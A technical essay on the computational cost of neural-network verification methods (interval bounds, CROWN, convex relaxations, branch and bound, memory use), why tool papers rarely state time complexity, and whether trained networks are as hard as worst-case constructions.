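1. Enclose each unstable ReLU in earlier layers between two lines. If its input sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is az, with a slope a between 0 and 1.
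2. Write the neuron's input sum as a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Replace each output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if it is negative.
3. Repeat this, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function. If every input may move by ε from a central value, this is the function's value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a special case of the formula in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

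In the earlier two-ReLU example, y = 2h₁ + h₂, and the input sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ 2(z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3 ≤ 5.

Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 6 on y, which was too loose to prove that y ≤ 5. Back-substitution proves this without enumerating the activation patterns, although the true maximum is 4.

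Step 1 needs l and u for every earlier neuron, so the program repeats the procedure for each layer. Substituting one layer into another for all w neurons means multiplying two w-by-w matrices, which takes w³ multiplications. Layer k needs about k such products, so the total grows as ℓ²w³. Zhang and colleagues derive this count for CROWN. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) give the same count for DeepPoly, a closely related method, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains the count as two nested loops over the layers.

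Back-substitution therefore takes about ℓw times as many multiplications as interval bounds, where ℓw is the number of neurons. For six layers of 50 neurons, the size of the ACAS Xu networks, interval bounds take ℓw² = 15,000 multiplications and back-substitution takes ℓ²w³ = 4.5 million. At ten billion multiplications per second, both finish in less than a millisecond. For six layers of 10,000 neurons, interval bounds take 6 × 10⁸ multiplications, or 0.06 seconds, and back-substitution takes 3.6 × 10¹³, or one hour.

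Back-substitution time grows with the square of the number of layers, ℓ. Unrolling a closed loop over 50 steps multiplies ℓ by about 50 and therefore the back-substitution time by about 2,500.

Measured times roughly fit the formula. On one processor core, Zhang and colleagues needed 1.37 seconds per image for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 49.28 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The larger network took 36 times as long, compared with the 32 times that the formula predicts. With two other ways of measuring the distance between images, it took about 57 times as long. The larger network also had larger input images, and the formula does not include image size.

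The ℓ²w³ count assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In convolutional networks, each neuron depends on only a small block of the previous layer, so most entries in the matrices are zero. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Müller and colleagues wrote a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that skips the zeros and stops substituting when further steps could not improve the result. This version proved a property of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. If that network had 34 equal, fully connected layers, ℓ²w³ would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, which would take 49 minutes at ten trillion per second.

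### Tighter bounds at a higher price

Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line. CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ −l and a = 0 otherwise. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, so its running time is that of back-substitution multiplied by the number of iterations.

For example, the function max(0, x) − x/2 is never negative. For x between −1 and 1, CROWN uses the slope a = 1 and gets the lower bound x/2, which can be as low as −½. Using a = ½ instead gives the exact bound, 0.

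A verifier that encloses the possible values in a zonotope has to transform each of the zonotope's line segments at every linear layer, which takes w² multiplications per segment. Every unstable ReLU adds a new segment to cover its approximation error. With d inputs, there can be d + kw segments after k layers, so if d is no larger than w, the total number of multiplications again grows as ℓ²w³. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that zonotope methods for ReLUs correspond to choosing parallel lines as the upper and lower bounds, whereas CROWN can choose the lower line's slope freely.

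Polynomial zonotopes can also represent sets with curved boundaries, because they allow products of the variables that describe the segments. If a program approximates each activation function with a quadratic, a set with 100 terms can grow to about 5,000 terms after one layer and 12.5 million after two. The program must keep merging terms to avoid this growth, and each merge adds error.

A linear program can use the exact lower limits of a ReLU, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line. These three conditions form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Computing the tightest bounds this way takes two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound. In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared a faster variant of this method with Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN. For a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds. The linear-programming variant took 20.8 seconds, 133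 times as long, and proved a safe radius about 10% larger.

Semidefinite programs express a ReLU as the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, then replace each product of two variables with a matrix entry. This lets them capture how neurons in the same layer depend on one another. But the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, and each iteration of a standard solver must factorise matrices of this size, which takes at least about (ℓw)³ steps.

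| Method | Cost grows as | 6 layers of 50 | 6 layers of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | ℓw² | 1.5 × 10⁴ | 6 × 10⁸ |
| CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes | ℓ²w³ | 4.5 × 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| α-CROWN, 100 iterations | 100 · ℓ²w³ | 4.5 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Linear programs for all neurons | 2ℓw programs | 600 programs | 120,000 programs |
| Semidefinite program | at least (ℓw)³ per iteration | 2.7 × 10⁷ per iteration | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ per iteration |

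### The convex relaxation barrier

Back-substitution and the linear programs above are convex relaxations, which replace the network's true behaviour with a larger set that has no dents or holes, so a computer can optimise over it quickly. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that if such a method encloses each ReLU separately, using only the range of that ReLU's input sum, it can't give a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles. In the two-ReLU example, that linear program gives a bound of 5, the same as CROWN.

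To find out how much this limit matters, the team solved the linear programs for every neuron of several networks. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs that classify handwritten digits. The true error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a small change to every pixel. A search for violations gives a lower bound on this share, and the three proof methods give upper bounds.

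| Training | Change per pixel | Search | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Linear programs | Greedy bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The greedy bounds come from a method similar to CROWN. For the first two networks, the linear programs improve on these bounds by about ten percentage points but remain far from the exact solver's results, and the exact solver ran out of time on some images. The network trained for provable bounds has a much smaller gap, so the barrier does not make every network hard to verify.

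*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit by bounding each neuron's output using its individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + h, where h = max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives h ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½, so the output is at most 1.5. But h is also at most 1 − x₂, because neither input exceeds 1, and this lowers the bound on the output to 1, the exact maximum. The triangle relaxation misses this second condition because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂.

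Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle method cannot give exact bounds for some simple functions of several inputs, whichever ReLU network is used to compute them. The maximum of two inputs is one such function, according to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*.

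Mao and colleagues also prove that a barrier remains even for methods that use the tightest convex relaxation of an entire layer. In their example, the first layer's two outputs u₁ and u₂ can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 for every actual input. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 at best. Scaling up the network's output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

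Treating several layers together does not remove the barrier. If a method treats up to 90% of the layers at a time, one can insert enough layers that do nothing between the two parts of the example that the method never treats both parts together. The proof works for any fraction below 100%, so a verifier that relies on relaxations has to combine them with something else to be complete.

### Splitting on neurons

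If the limit in the two-ReLU example is 4.5, CROWN's bound of 5 no longer proves the specification. A branch-and-bound verifier then picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. In each, that neuron is linear and needs no enclosing lines.

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3 | 5 |
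| h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ + 2 | 4 |
| h₂ on | 2x₁ + 2 | 4 |
| h₁ off | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 | 2 |
| h₁ on | 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1 | 5 |

If the verifier splits on h₂ first, the bounds on both halves are below 4.5 and the proof takes three bounds. If it starts with h₁, the "on" half still has a bound of 5. Splitting that half on h₂ gives a bound of 4 in both parts, so the proof takes five bounds in total.

With k unstable neurons, each branch of the search ends after at most k splits, because the network is then linear. The tree therefore has at most 2ᵏ leaves and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems. For a network with six layers of 50 neurons, back-substitution takes 0.45 milliseconds at ten billion multiplications per second. At one back-substitution per subproblem, a full tree would take 16 minutes for 20 unstable neurons and 31 years for 40.

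Each split also adds a condition, such as z₂ ≥ 0. A linear program can include it directly, but solving one for every subproblem is slow. β-CROWN instead adds βz₂ to the upper bound, where β ≥ 0. The bound stays correct because z₂ is not negative in that subproblem. β-CROWN adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient steps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this reduces the work to matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can still handle many subproblems at once.

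Tighter bounds take longer to compute for each subproblem but can shrink the search tree. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with single-neuron bounds has to examine 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. With the tightest relaxation of each layer, it has to examine only one, and the computing time grows polynomially in this example. The comparison assumes that the verifier must find the exact maximum. A verifier that only has to prove that the maximum stays below a generous limit can stop much earlier.

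*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) compared the running time and number of problems solved for α-CROWN, PRIMA (which relaxes groups of neurons together) and its own method, DeepMIP. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, α-CROWN solved 207 problems with a reported time of 38 seconds, PRIMA solved 504 with a time of 123 seconds, and DeepMIP solved 581 with a time of 302 seconds. DeepMIP solved 15% more problems than PRIMA but took more than twice as long.

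### Splitting on inputs

A verifier can also split the allowed inputs into smaller boxes. Within each box, fewer neurons are unstable, and the lines that bound the remaining unstable neurons are closer together. If each side must be divided into 16 equal parts before the bounds are tight enough, an even grid over d inputs has 16ᵈ boxes, which is about a million for five inputs and about 10⁹⁴⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small image. Input splitting therefore suits controllers with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

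Unlike neuron splitting, input splitting may never finish. Suppose the limit in the two-ReLU example is exactly 4. The specification holds, and splitting on h₂ proves it immediately. With input splitting, some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where y is 4. In a square box of side s at that corner, h₂ is still unstable, and CROWN's bound is 4 + s/2. This is above 4 however small s is, so the verifier keeps splitting forever.

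### Cutting planes and learned clauses

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. In the two-ReLU example, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, yet the triangles allow h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. Adding h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 gives

y = h₁ + (h₁ + h₂) ≤ 2 + 2 = 4,

which is the exact maximum, without any splitting.

Verifiers can find such inequalities during the search. Suppose a verifier proves, while searching one part of the tree, that no violation has h₃ on, h₈ off and h₁₂ on. It can then skip this combination everywhere else, which removes an eighth of all activation patterns. NeuralSAT, a verifier based on methods for logic formulas, stores the combination as a clause. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, turns it into the linear inequality a₃ + (1 − a₈) + a₁₂ ≤ 2, where aᵢ is 1 when neuron i is on and 0 when it is off.

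Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN combines cutting planes with branch and bound, and how it passes some smaller networks, along with bounds from α-CROWN, to a mixed-integer solver.

The worst case is still exponential, as far as anyone knows. If every combination the verifier learns involves all k unstable neurons, each combination removes only one of the 2ᵏ patterns. A record of all the splits, cuts and clauses is a proof that the specification holds. If each step is easy to check and NP differs from coNP, no choice of cuts keeps this proof to polynomial length for every true specification.

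### Memory

A verifier can run out of memory long before it reaches its time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. Back-substitution also stores matrices of coefficients. The graphics processors available at VNN-COMP 2026 had 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of spreading α,β-CROWN's calculations over two graphics processors. Tensor parallelism gives each processor half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients. For a network with one hidden layer of the size above, this cut peak memory from 26,826 to 13,513 megabytes per processor. In deeper networks, computing exact bounds for the intermediate neurons would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so the program uses interval bounds instead. The final bounds remain correct but become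 much looser. For the networks labelled 256×4 and 256×6, they differed from the single-processor bounds by up to 5.6 and 792, respectively.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each processor assembles a layer's full matrix just before using it and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, and the bounds are identical to the last bit. This method saves less memory because each processor still holds all the coefficients.

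| Task | One processor | Each of two, with divided weights |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, 4 layers of 4,096 | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB |
| CROWN, 8 layers of 4,096 | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| Branch and bound, 256×6 network, batches of 512 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| Branch and bound, 256×6 network, batches of 4,096 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

Dividing the weights between two processors does not help branch and bound. The weights of the 256×6 network take only 1.5 megabytes. Almost all the memory holds the adjustable slopes, because each subproblem in a batch has its own set. Early runs seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two processors, but the two versions had worked on different numbers of subproblems. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin made both versions do the same work, the advantage disappeared.

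Memory limits how many subproblems a processor can handle at once. In these measurements, each additional subproblem in a batch took about 0.37 megabytes, so a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold roughly 65,000. A tree with 2⁴⁰ subproblems would need about 17 million batches.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing either the slopes or the input region among processors. Dividing the subproblems evenly among 1,024 processors would make the search at most 1,024 times as fast, and in the worst case ten more unstable neurons would cancel that speedup.

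## Why papers on verification tools rarely state time complexity

Papers that introduce a way of computing bounds often state the time complexity of computing one bound, as the CROWN paper does with ℓ²w³, but papers that present a complete tool seldom say how its total running time grows. Ferlez and Shoukry write in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for verification algorithms, "relatively little attention has been paid to an analysis of their computational ...". Theorists have since published many results, but most concern the verification problem itself or algorithms that enumerate regions, and few concern the tools that engineers run.

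### What five tool papers report

Five papers give a rough idea of how common the omission is, though they are a small sample, not a survey. Katz and colleagues present Reluplex, and Ivanov and colleagues present Verisig. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents β-CROWN. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to activation functions other than ReLU. The table covers the main text of each paper, but not the appendices.

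| Tool | Cost of one bound | Limit on the number of subproblems | Experiment on growth with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | No | 2ⁿ, for the simpler method that Reluplex improves on | No, all 45 networks have the same size |
| Verisig | No formula, but the same calculation for each layer | No, only a remark that paths can multiply exponentially with the number of steps | Yes, for the network without the plant |
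| β-CROWN | Same order of growth as CROWN if β is fixed | No, only measured averages | No |
| Marabou 2.0 | No | No | No, only a comparison with an older version |
| GenBaB | No formula | No | Partly, as problems solved at several widths |

None of the five papers gives both the cost of a bound and a useful limit on the number of subproblems. Wang and colleagues come closest on cost, and they also count the variables that β-CROWN must optimise. If every neuron's bounds have their own variables, the number grows as ℓ²w² for ℓ layers of w neurons. Sharing variables within each layer reduces this to ℓ²w, which is 10,000 times fewer for layers of 10,000 neurons.

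A tool can even enter a competition before its developers have published the algorithm. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four closed-loop verifiers were tried on 12 problems. The developers of one, CROWN-Reach, were still writing the paper on its algorithm, although the code was already public. The entry for CORA states that many operations on polynomial zonotopes take polynomial time, but gives no exponents.

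The teams do not say why they leave out a fuller analysis, so the possible reasons below are inferences from what they chose to report.

### Worst-case bounds predict little

The limit of 2ⁿ subproblems is well known in the field but of little practical use. It is about 10⁹⁰ for each ACAS Xu network, whatever the specification. Katz and colleagues recorded how often Reluplex actually split a problem. The table shows averages per network for six of the properties they proved.

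| Property | Networks | Splits | Seconds | Deepest nesting of splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 570 | 297 | 21 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,240 | 670 | 22 |
| 1 | 41 | 37,131 | 9,622 | 47 |
| 2 | 1 | 88,388 | 463 | 55 |
| 10 | 1 | 88,520 | 19,944 | 49 |
| 6 | 1 | 548,496 | 180,288 | 50 |

Knowing the search depth in advance would not have helped much, because splits nested 50 deep allow 2⁵⁰ subproblems, about two billion times the number of splits that property 6 needed. Marabou later produced checkable proofs for 113 ACAS Xu problems. Wu and colleagues report that these proofs had 1.46 million final subproblems in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof.

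*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still describes Reluplex as efficient in practice because many ReLUs never need a split. This observation comes from experiments, and an engineer can't use it to predict how Reluplex will perform on a larger network.

Authors have good reason not to offer 2ⁿ as a forecast, but they could state a limit in terms of unstable neurons, meaning those the bounds leave undecided, and report how many there were. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds settled all the others. If this happened on every branch, a network with 300 ReLUs would have at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, final subproblems. That is still far too high as a prediction, but it shows that the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total.

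### Networks of the same size can need very different amounts of work

The networks in the Reluplex experiment all have the same layers, yet Reluplex needed about 960 times as many splits per network for property 6 as for property 4. Verification time also varies for closed loops, even with a single controller. For Mountain Car, Ivanov and colleagues needed 465 seconds to verify starting positions between −0.50 and −0.48, but 1,336 seconds for an interval half as wide, from −0.41 to −0.40. The proof is slower near either end of the starting range because the car may reach the edge of the track, where its equations of motion change.

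A larger network can also be easier to verify. On networks that classify small colour images, the faster version of β-CROWN needed an average of 208,018 branches for a network called Base, but only 41 for a larger one called Deep.

Network size still has some effect when other factors are similar. Shi and colleagues trained four-layer networks of different widths in the same way. For each network, they selected up to 100 problems that CROWN could not prove and a search for violations could not refute. They gave GenBaB 300 seconds per problem.

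| Neurons per layer | Solved with sine activations | Solved with GeLU activations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 82 |
| 200 | 35 | 65 |
| 500 | 22 | 39 |

Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car controllers with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, then timed how long Verisig and a mixed-integer program took to compute the possible outputs for the same range of inputs. Verisig's time grew in proportion to the number of layers, because it repeats the same calculation for each one. The mixed-integer program, which approximated each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces, was faster on small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with depth.

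In one series, however, the mixed-integer program was much faster on the nine-layer network than on the eight-layer one. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the solver exploited a peculiarity of that problem, and they warn that nobody knows which network will trigger the worst case. Testing several networks of each size would show how common such exceptions are, so variation between networks makes a scaling experiment more laborious but not impossible.

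### External solvers and tuned settings

Many tools hand part of the work to external programs. Verisig and CROWN-Reach use Flow\*, and Marabou 2.0 can pass a whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. When Katz and colleagues tried Gurobi on eight simple ACAS Xu properties, it solved three in about a second each and did not solve the other five within four hours. Its logs show that the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting. A formula based on the network's layers and widths would not have predicted which properties Gurobi could solve.

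The time per split can also vary. Reluplex made almost the same number of splits for properties 2 and 10, but property 10 took 43 times as long. Between splits, Reluplex uses the simplex method, which repeatedly adjusts a candidate solution, and the number of adjustments depends on the problem. Reluplex also tries to repair a ReLU's values five times before splitting on it, a limit chosen by experiment.

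*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) notes that most verifiers have dozens of settings or use solvers that do. On small networks for handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver 80% of the time budget before branch and bound started, so the measured time partly reflects the budget they chose. Marabou's default search is random, so the same problem can take a different time on each run.

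For these reasons, a formula for total seconds is unrealistic, but authors can express running time in terms of calls to the external solver. Ferlez and Shoukry, for example, state theirs as a multiple of the time needed to solve one linear program. A tool paper could likewise report how many times the tool calls its solver and the size of the problem it solves in each call.

Heuristics need not prevent analysis either. Shi and colleagues explain in one sentence that GenBaB's rule for choosing the next neuron doesn't change the order of growth, because computing bounds for the new subproblems takes most of the time.

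### Hardware and software

A change of machine can affect measured time more than a change in the size of the network. Wang and colleagues compare β-CROWN with an older verifier called BaBSR, which solves linear programs on an ordinary processor. With the same rule for choosing splits, the averages on the Base network were:

| Verifier | Branches | Seconds | Branches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
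| BaBSR, with linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 | 0.4 |
| β-CROWN, on a graphics processor | 509,609 | 226 | 2,250 |

β-CROWN handled about 5,000 times as many branches per second. The processor accounts for only part of this, because β-CROWN also replaces the linear programs with cheaper bounds. The BaBSR figures came from its own developers, and both averages include problems that hit the one-hour limit.

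Software also affects running time. The Marabou team made one preparatory step about 60 times as fast by reorganising a data structure. JuliaReach's developers, whose verifier was also in the 2026 closed-loop competition, had to rework their libraries after updates to the Julia compiler slowed the old code significantly.

Even running times are hard to compare fairly. König points out that a CPU-based tool can work on a separate problem on each core, while a GPU-based tool usually needs the whole device for one problem. Running the problems one after another can therefore make the CPU-based tool look slower than it would be in practice.

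But these differences are a reason to report complexity, because the number of multiplications per bound and the number of branches don't depend on the processor. Readers can still compare these counts years later. Wang and colleagues already report average branch counts alongside their running times.

### No agreed measure of size

Notation also differs between papers. The β-CROWN paper uses d for the number of neurons in a layer, while the GenBaB paper, which has several of the same authors, uses it for the number of inputs.

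A more serious difficulty is that the number of neurons does not always measure the size of the whole problem. GenBaB can verify image transformers and recurrent networks, which multiply neurons' outputs together. It can also verify a network that plans the output of power stations, along with equations that describe the electricity grid. These equations contain sines, products and squares, which are not counted as neurons.

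For such problems, authors could count the nonlinear operations that a verifier has to enclose. For an ordinary controller, they could report the number of inputs, the number of layers and the layer widths separately. Different conventions make papers harder to compare, but any author can still define a measure and state a formula in terms of it.

### What competitions and journals reward

Competitions reward tools for solving problems within a time limit, and many papers report the same kind of result. Shi and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that average time can make the better verifier look worse. Suppose one tool solves ten easy problems in one second each and fails on ten hard ones. A second tool solves the easy problems just as quickly and also solves the hard ones, in 100 seconds each. The second tool is better, but its average time over solved problems is 50.5 seconds,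 compared with one second for the first.

Shi and colleagues therefore plot the number of problems solved against the time allowed. The plot shows whether more time would help on the networks tested, but not how much more time a larger network would need. They use "scalability" to mean the largest network on which a tool solves a chosen number of problems. If the threshold is 20 problems out of 100, GenBaB reaches it on sine networks with four layers of 500 neurons, while the same verifier without splitting misses it even with layers of 100. GenBaB might reach the threshold on larger networks if it had more than 300 seconds per problem, but extra time would not help the version without splitting.

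Totals also hide differences between tools. König ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 problems with ReLU networks for handwritten digits. At least one verifier solved 1,913 of the problems, but all five solved only 42. A single growth curve for all verifiers would describe few of these problems well, and a tool's rank depends partly on which problems the organisers include.

Publication incentives may favor solving one more benchmark over carefully analyzing time complexity. Sasaki and colleagues remark that traditional publications usually require new techniques. König writes that researchers often create benchmarks just to test their own method, and that several methods have claimed the best performance without a direct comparison. This explanation is plausible, but none of these papers presents evidence that reviewers reject or undervalue complexity analysis.

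### What authors could state today

The number of subproblems on a new, trained network is the part that nobody can yet predict well. Leaving out a formula for it is reasonable. Much of the rest seems to be missing out of habit, because authors could already state the following:

| Quantity | What a paper could state |
|---|---|
| Time for one bound | A formula in layers and widths, or the number and size of solver calls |
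| Memory | Storage for the weights and for each subproblem in a batch |
| Horizon T | Growth with T if the tool keeps a fixed number of sets, or with T² if it back-substitutes through the unrolled loop |
| State variables | 2ᵈ parts each time the tool halves the range of d variables |
| Subproblems | At most 2ᵏ final subproblems when splitting on k unstable neurons, with measured counts beside it |

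Evaluating these formulas for the cruise controller takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The controller has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each and an output layer, so ℓ²w³ is 6² × 20³ = 288,000 multiplications. Over 50 steps, not counting the plant, bounding the controller once per step takes about 14 million multiplications. Back-substituting through the whole unrolled loop takes about 720 million, again without the plant, but can keep track of dependencies between steps.

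If the bounds are too loose, the engineer can divide the set of starting states into smaller parts. Four of the six state variables start from a range, while both accelerations start at exactly zero. Halving each of the four ranges gives 16 parts and raises the number of multiplications from 14 million to about 230 million. These counts measure the computation each attempt needs, but not whether the proof will succeed.

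### Repeated verification of controllers

Verifying an image classifier may require one answer per image, but verifying a controller can require many analyses for a single answer. Ferlez and Shoukry give this as a reason why complexity matters especially for controllers. In the Mountain Car study, Verisig followed the loop for up to 112 steps from each of 12 starting intervals, and it had to bound the network's output at every step, as many as 1,221 times in total.

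Some systems also switch between networks. In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance problem from the 2026 competition, the aircraft receives new advice every second, and the previous advice determines which of nine networks gives it. If the previous advice differs across the verifier's set of possible states, the verifier has to analyse several networks for the next second of flight.

Ivanov and colleagues suggested training the controller further near the starting position from which the car had violated its specification. But this changes the weights, so the 12 proofs for the other intervals no longer apply. Repeating all 12 takes about three hours after each retraining if the new controller is equally hard to verify. An engineer who also wants to double the width of the layers needs to know whether the next round of proofs will take six hours or 24.

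Preparation time can also matter more for controllers. GenBaB first builds a table of good places to split each activation function, which took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks and 112 seconds for sine networks. Shi and colleagues call this negligible because one table can be reused for any number of problems on the same network. If an engineer checks one specification after each round of training and has to rebuild the table, every round includes the full preparation time.

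Reusing work from earlier runs could reduce verification time. The Marabou developers plan to support this because many applications involve a series of similar queries. None of the five tool papers reports how long it takes to prove a specification again after a small change to the weights. With such reuse, this would be the most useful figure for an engineer who retrains a controller every day.

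## Whether trained networks are as hard as the worst case

Theorists build the networks in hardness proofs by hand, and some depend on exact numerical coincidences. In Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction, for example, a tiny change to one weight can change the answer to the verification problem. Training produces such coincidences only by accident. If every hard case needed them, verification would be fast for almost all trained networks.

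The simplex method for linear programs is a precedent for this hope. It takes exponential time on some specially built problems but is fast in practice. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to a problem's numbers and averages the running time over the noise. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial even for the worst original problem.

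### Adding noise to hard networks

Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that exact verification has no such guarantee, under a standard assumption. The result concerns networks whose weights and biases originally lie between −1 and 1 and each receive independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. If a sound and complete verifier had a polynomial running time, averaged over this noise, for every original network, then NP would lie in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

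The proof uses the reduction with four ReLUs per clause. For a formula with m clauses, the network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Because u may be only 1 for an unsatisfiable formula, the reduction's threshold leaves a margin of 1/6 on each side, however long the formula is. But the noise changes up to 14m + 4 weights and biases, and the effects of these changes can add up. Soltanalian bounds the total shift in the output by adding the largest possible effect of each change. On average this bound is about 0.009m, which exceeds 1/6 for formulas with 19 or more clauses.

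The margin therefore has to grow with the formula. A theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001 makes this possible by showing that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For these formulas, u is either 0 or at least m/10, so the maximum is either m/3 or at most m/3 − m/30. A threshold halfway between these two values leaves a margin of m/60.

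| Clauses | Average bound on the shift | Margin if u may be 1 | Margin if u is at least m/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.17 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | 900 | 0.17 | 1,667 |

The margin in the last column is always almost twice the average bound. Random variation around that average grows only as the square root of m, so noise is even less likely to flip the answer for long formulas than for short ones. The probability of a flip is at most e^(−m/8), or about one in 3,000 for 64 clauses.

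A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for these formulas. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The verifier's answer about the noisy network would almost always be right for the formula too.

Soltanalian also measured how the margin affects the result by combining copies of the network for the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula. The noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the answer in half of the trials stayed near 0.0011 from one copy to 128. With one unsatisfiable copy and 127 satisfiable ones, it fell to 0.0000085. In practice, the answer usually stayed the same under much more noise than the bound covers. At a standard deviation of 0.042, about 86 times the theorem's level, it was unchanged in 69.5% of trials with one copy and 99.1% with 128.

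So exact coincidences are not the only source of hardness. But the theorem adds noise to a hand-built worst-case network, and training does not produce networks that way. Soltanalian notes that training could create margins that make verification easy. The construction also needs one input per variable of the formula, so it does not apply to families of controllers with only four or six inputs.

When an opponent chooses the noise, however, finding a violation is ∃ℝ-complete. Wurm proves that this holds even if the weights' allowed ranges shrink as the network grows.

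Hardness also describes how solving time grows with problem size, so small instances of a hard problem can be easy. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

### Regions in random and trained networks

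Counting linear regions is another way to compare real networks with the worst case. Hanin and Rolnick argue heuristically that a random network with n ReLUs and d inputs has at most about nᵈ/d! regions on average, regardless of depth. The table compares this estimate with the worst-case bounds for networks of the same shape as the controllers described earlier.

| Shape | Varying inputs | Worst-case bound | Estimate for random weights |
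|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 layers of 20 | 3 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁵ |
| Robot navigation, 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| Cart, 3 layers of 100 | 4 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁸ |
| Digit classifier, 6 layers of 50 | 784 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A network of the cruise controller's shape has an estimated 170,000 regions, which is few enough to enumerate. At a thousand linear programs per second, checking one inequality in each region takes under three minutes. The digit classifier has more inputs than neurons, so the bound for random networks is 2ⁿ, the same as in the worst case.

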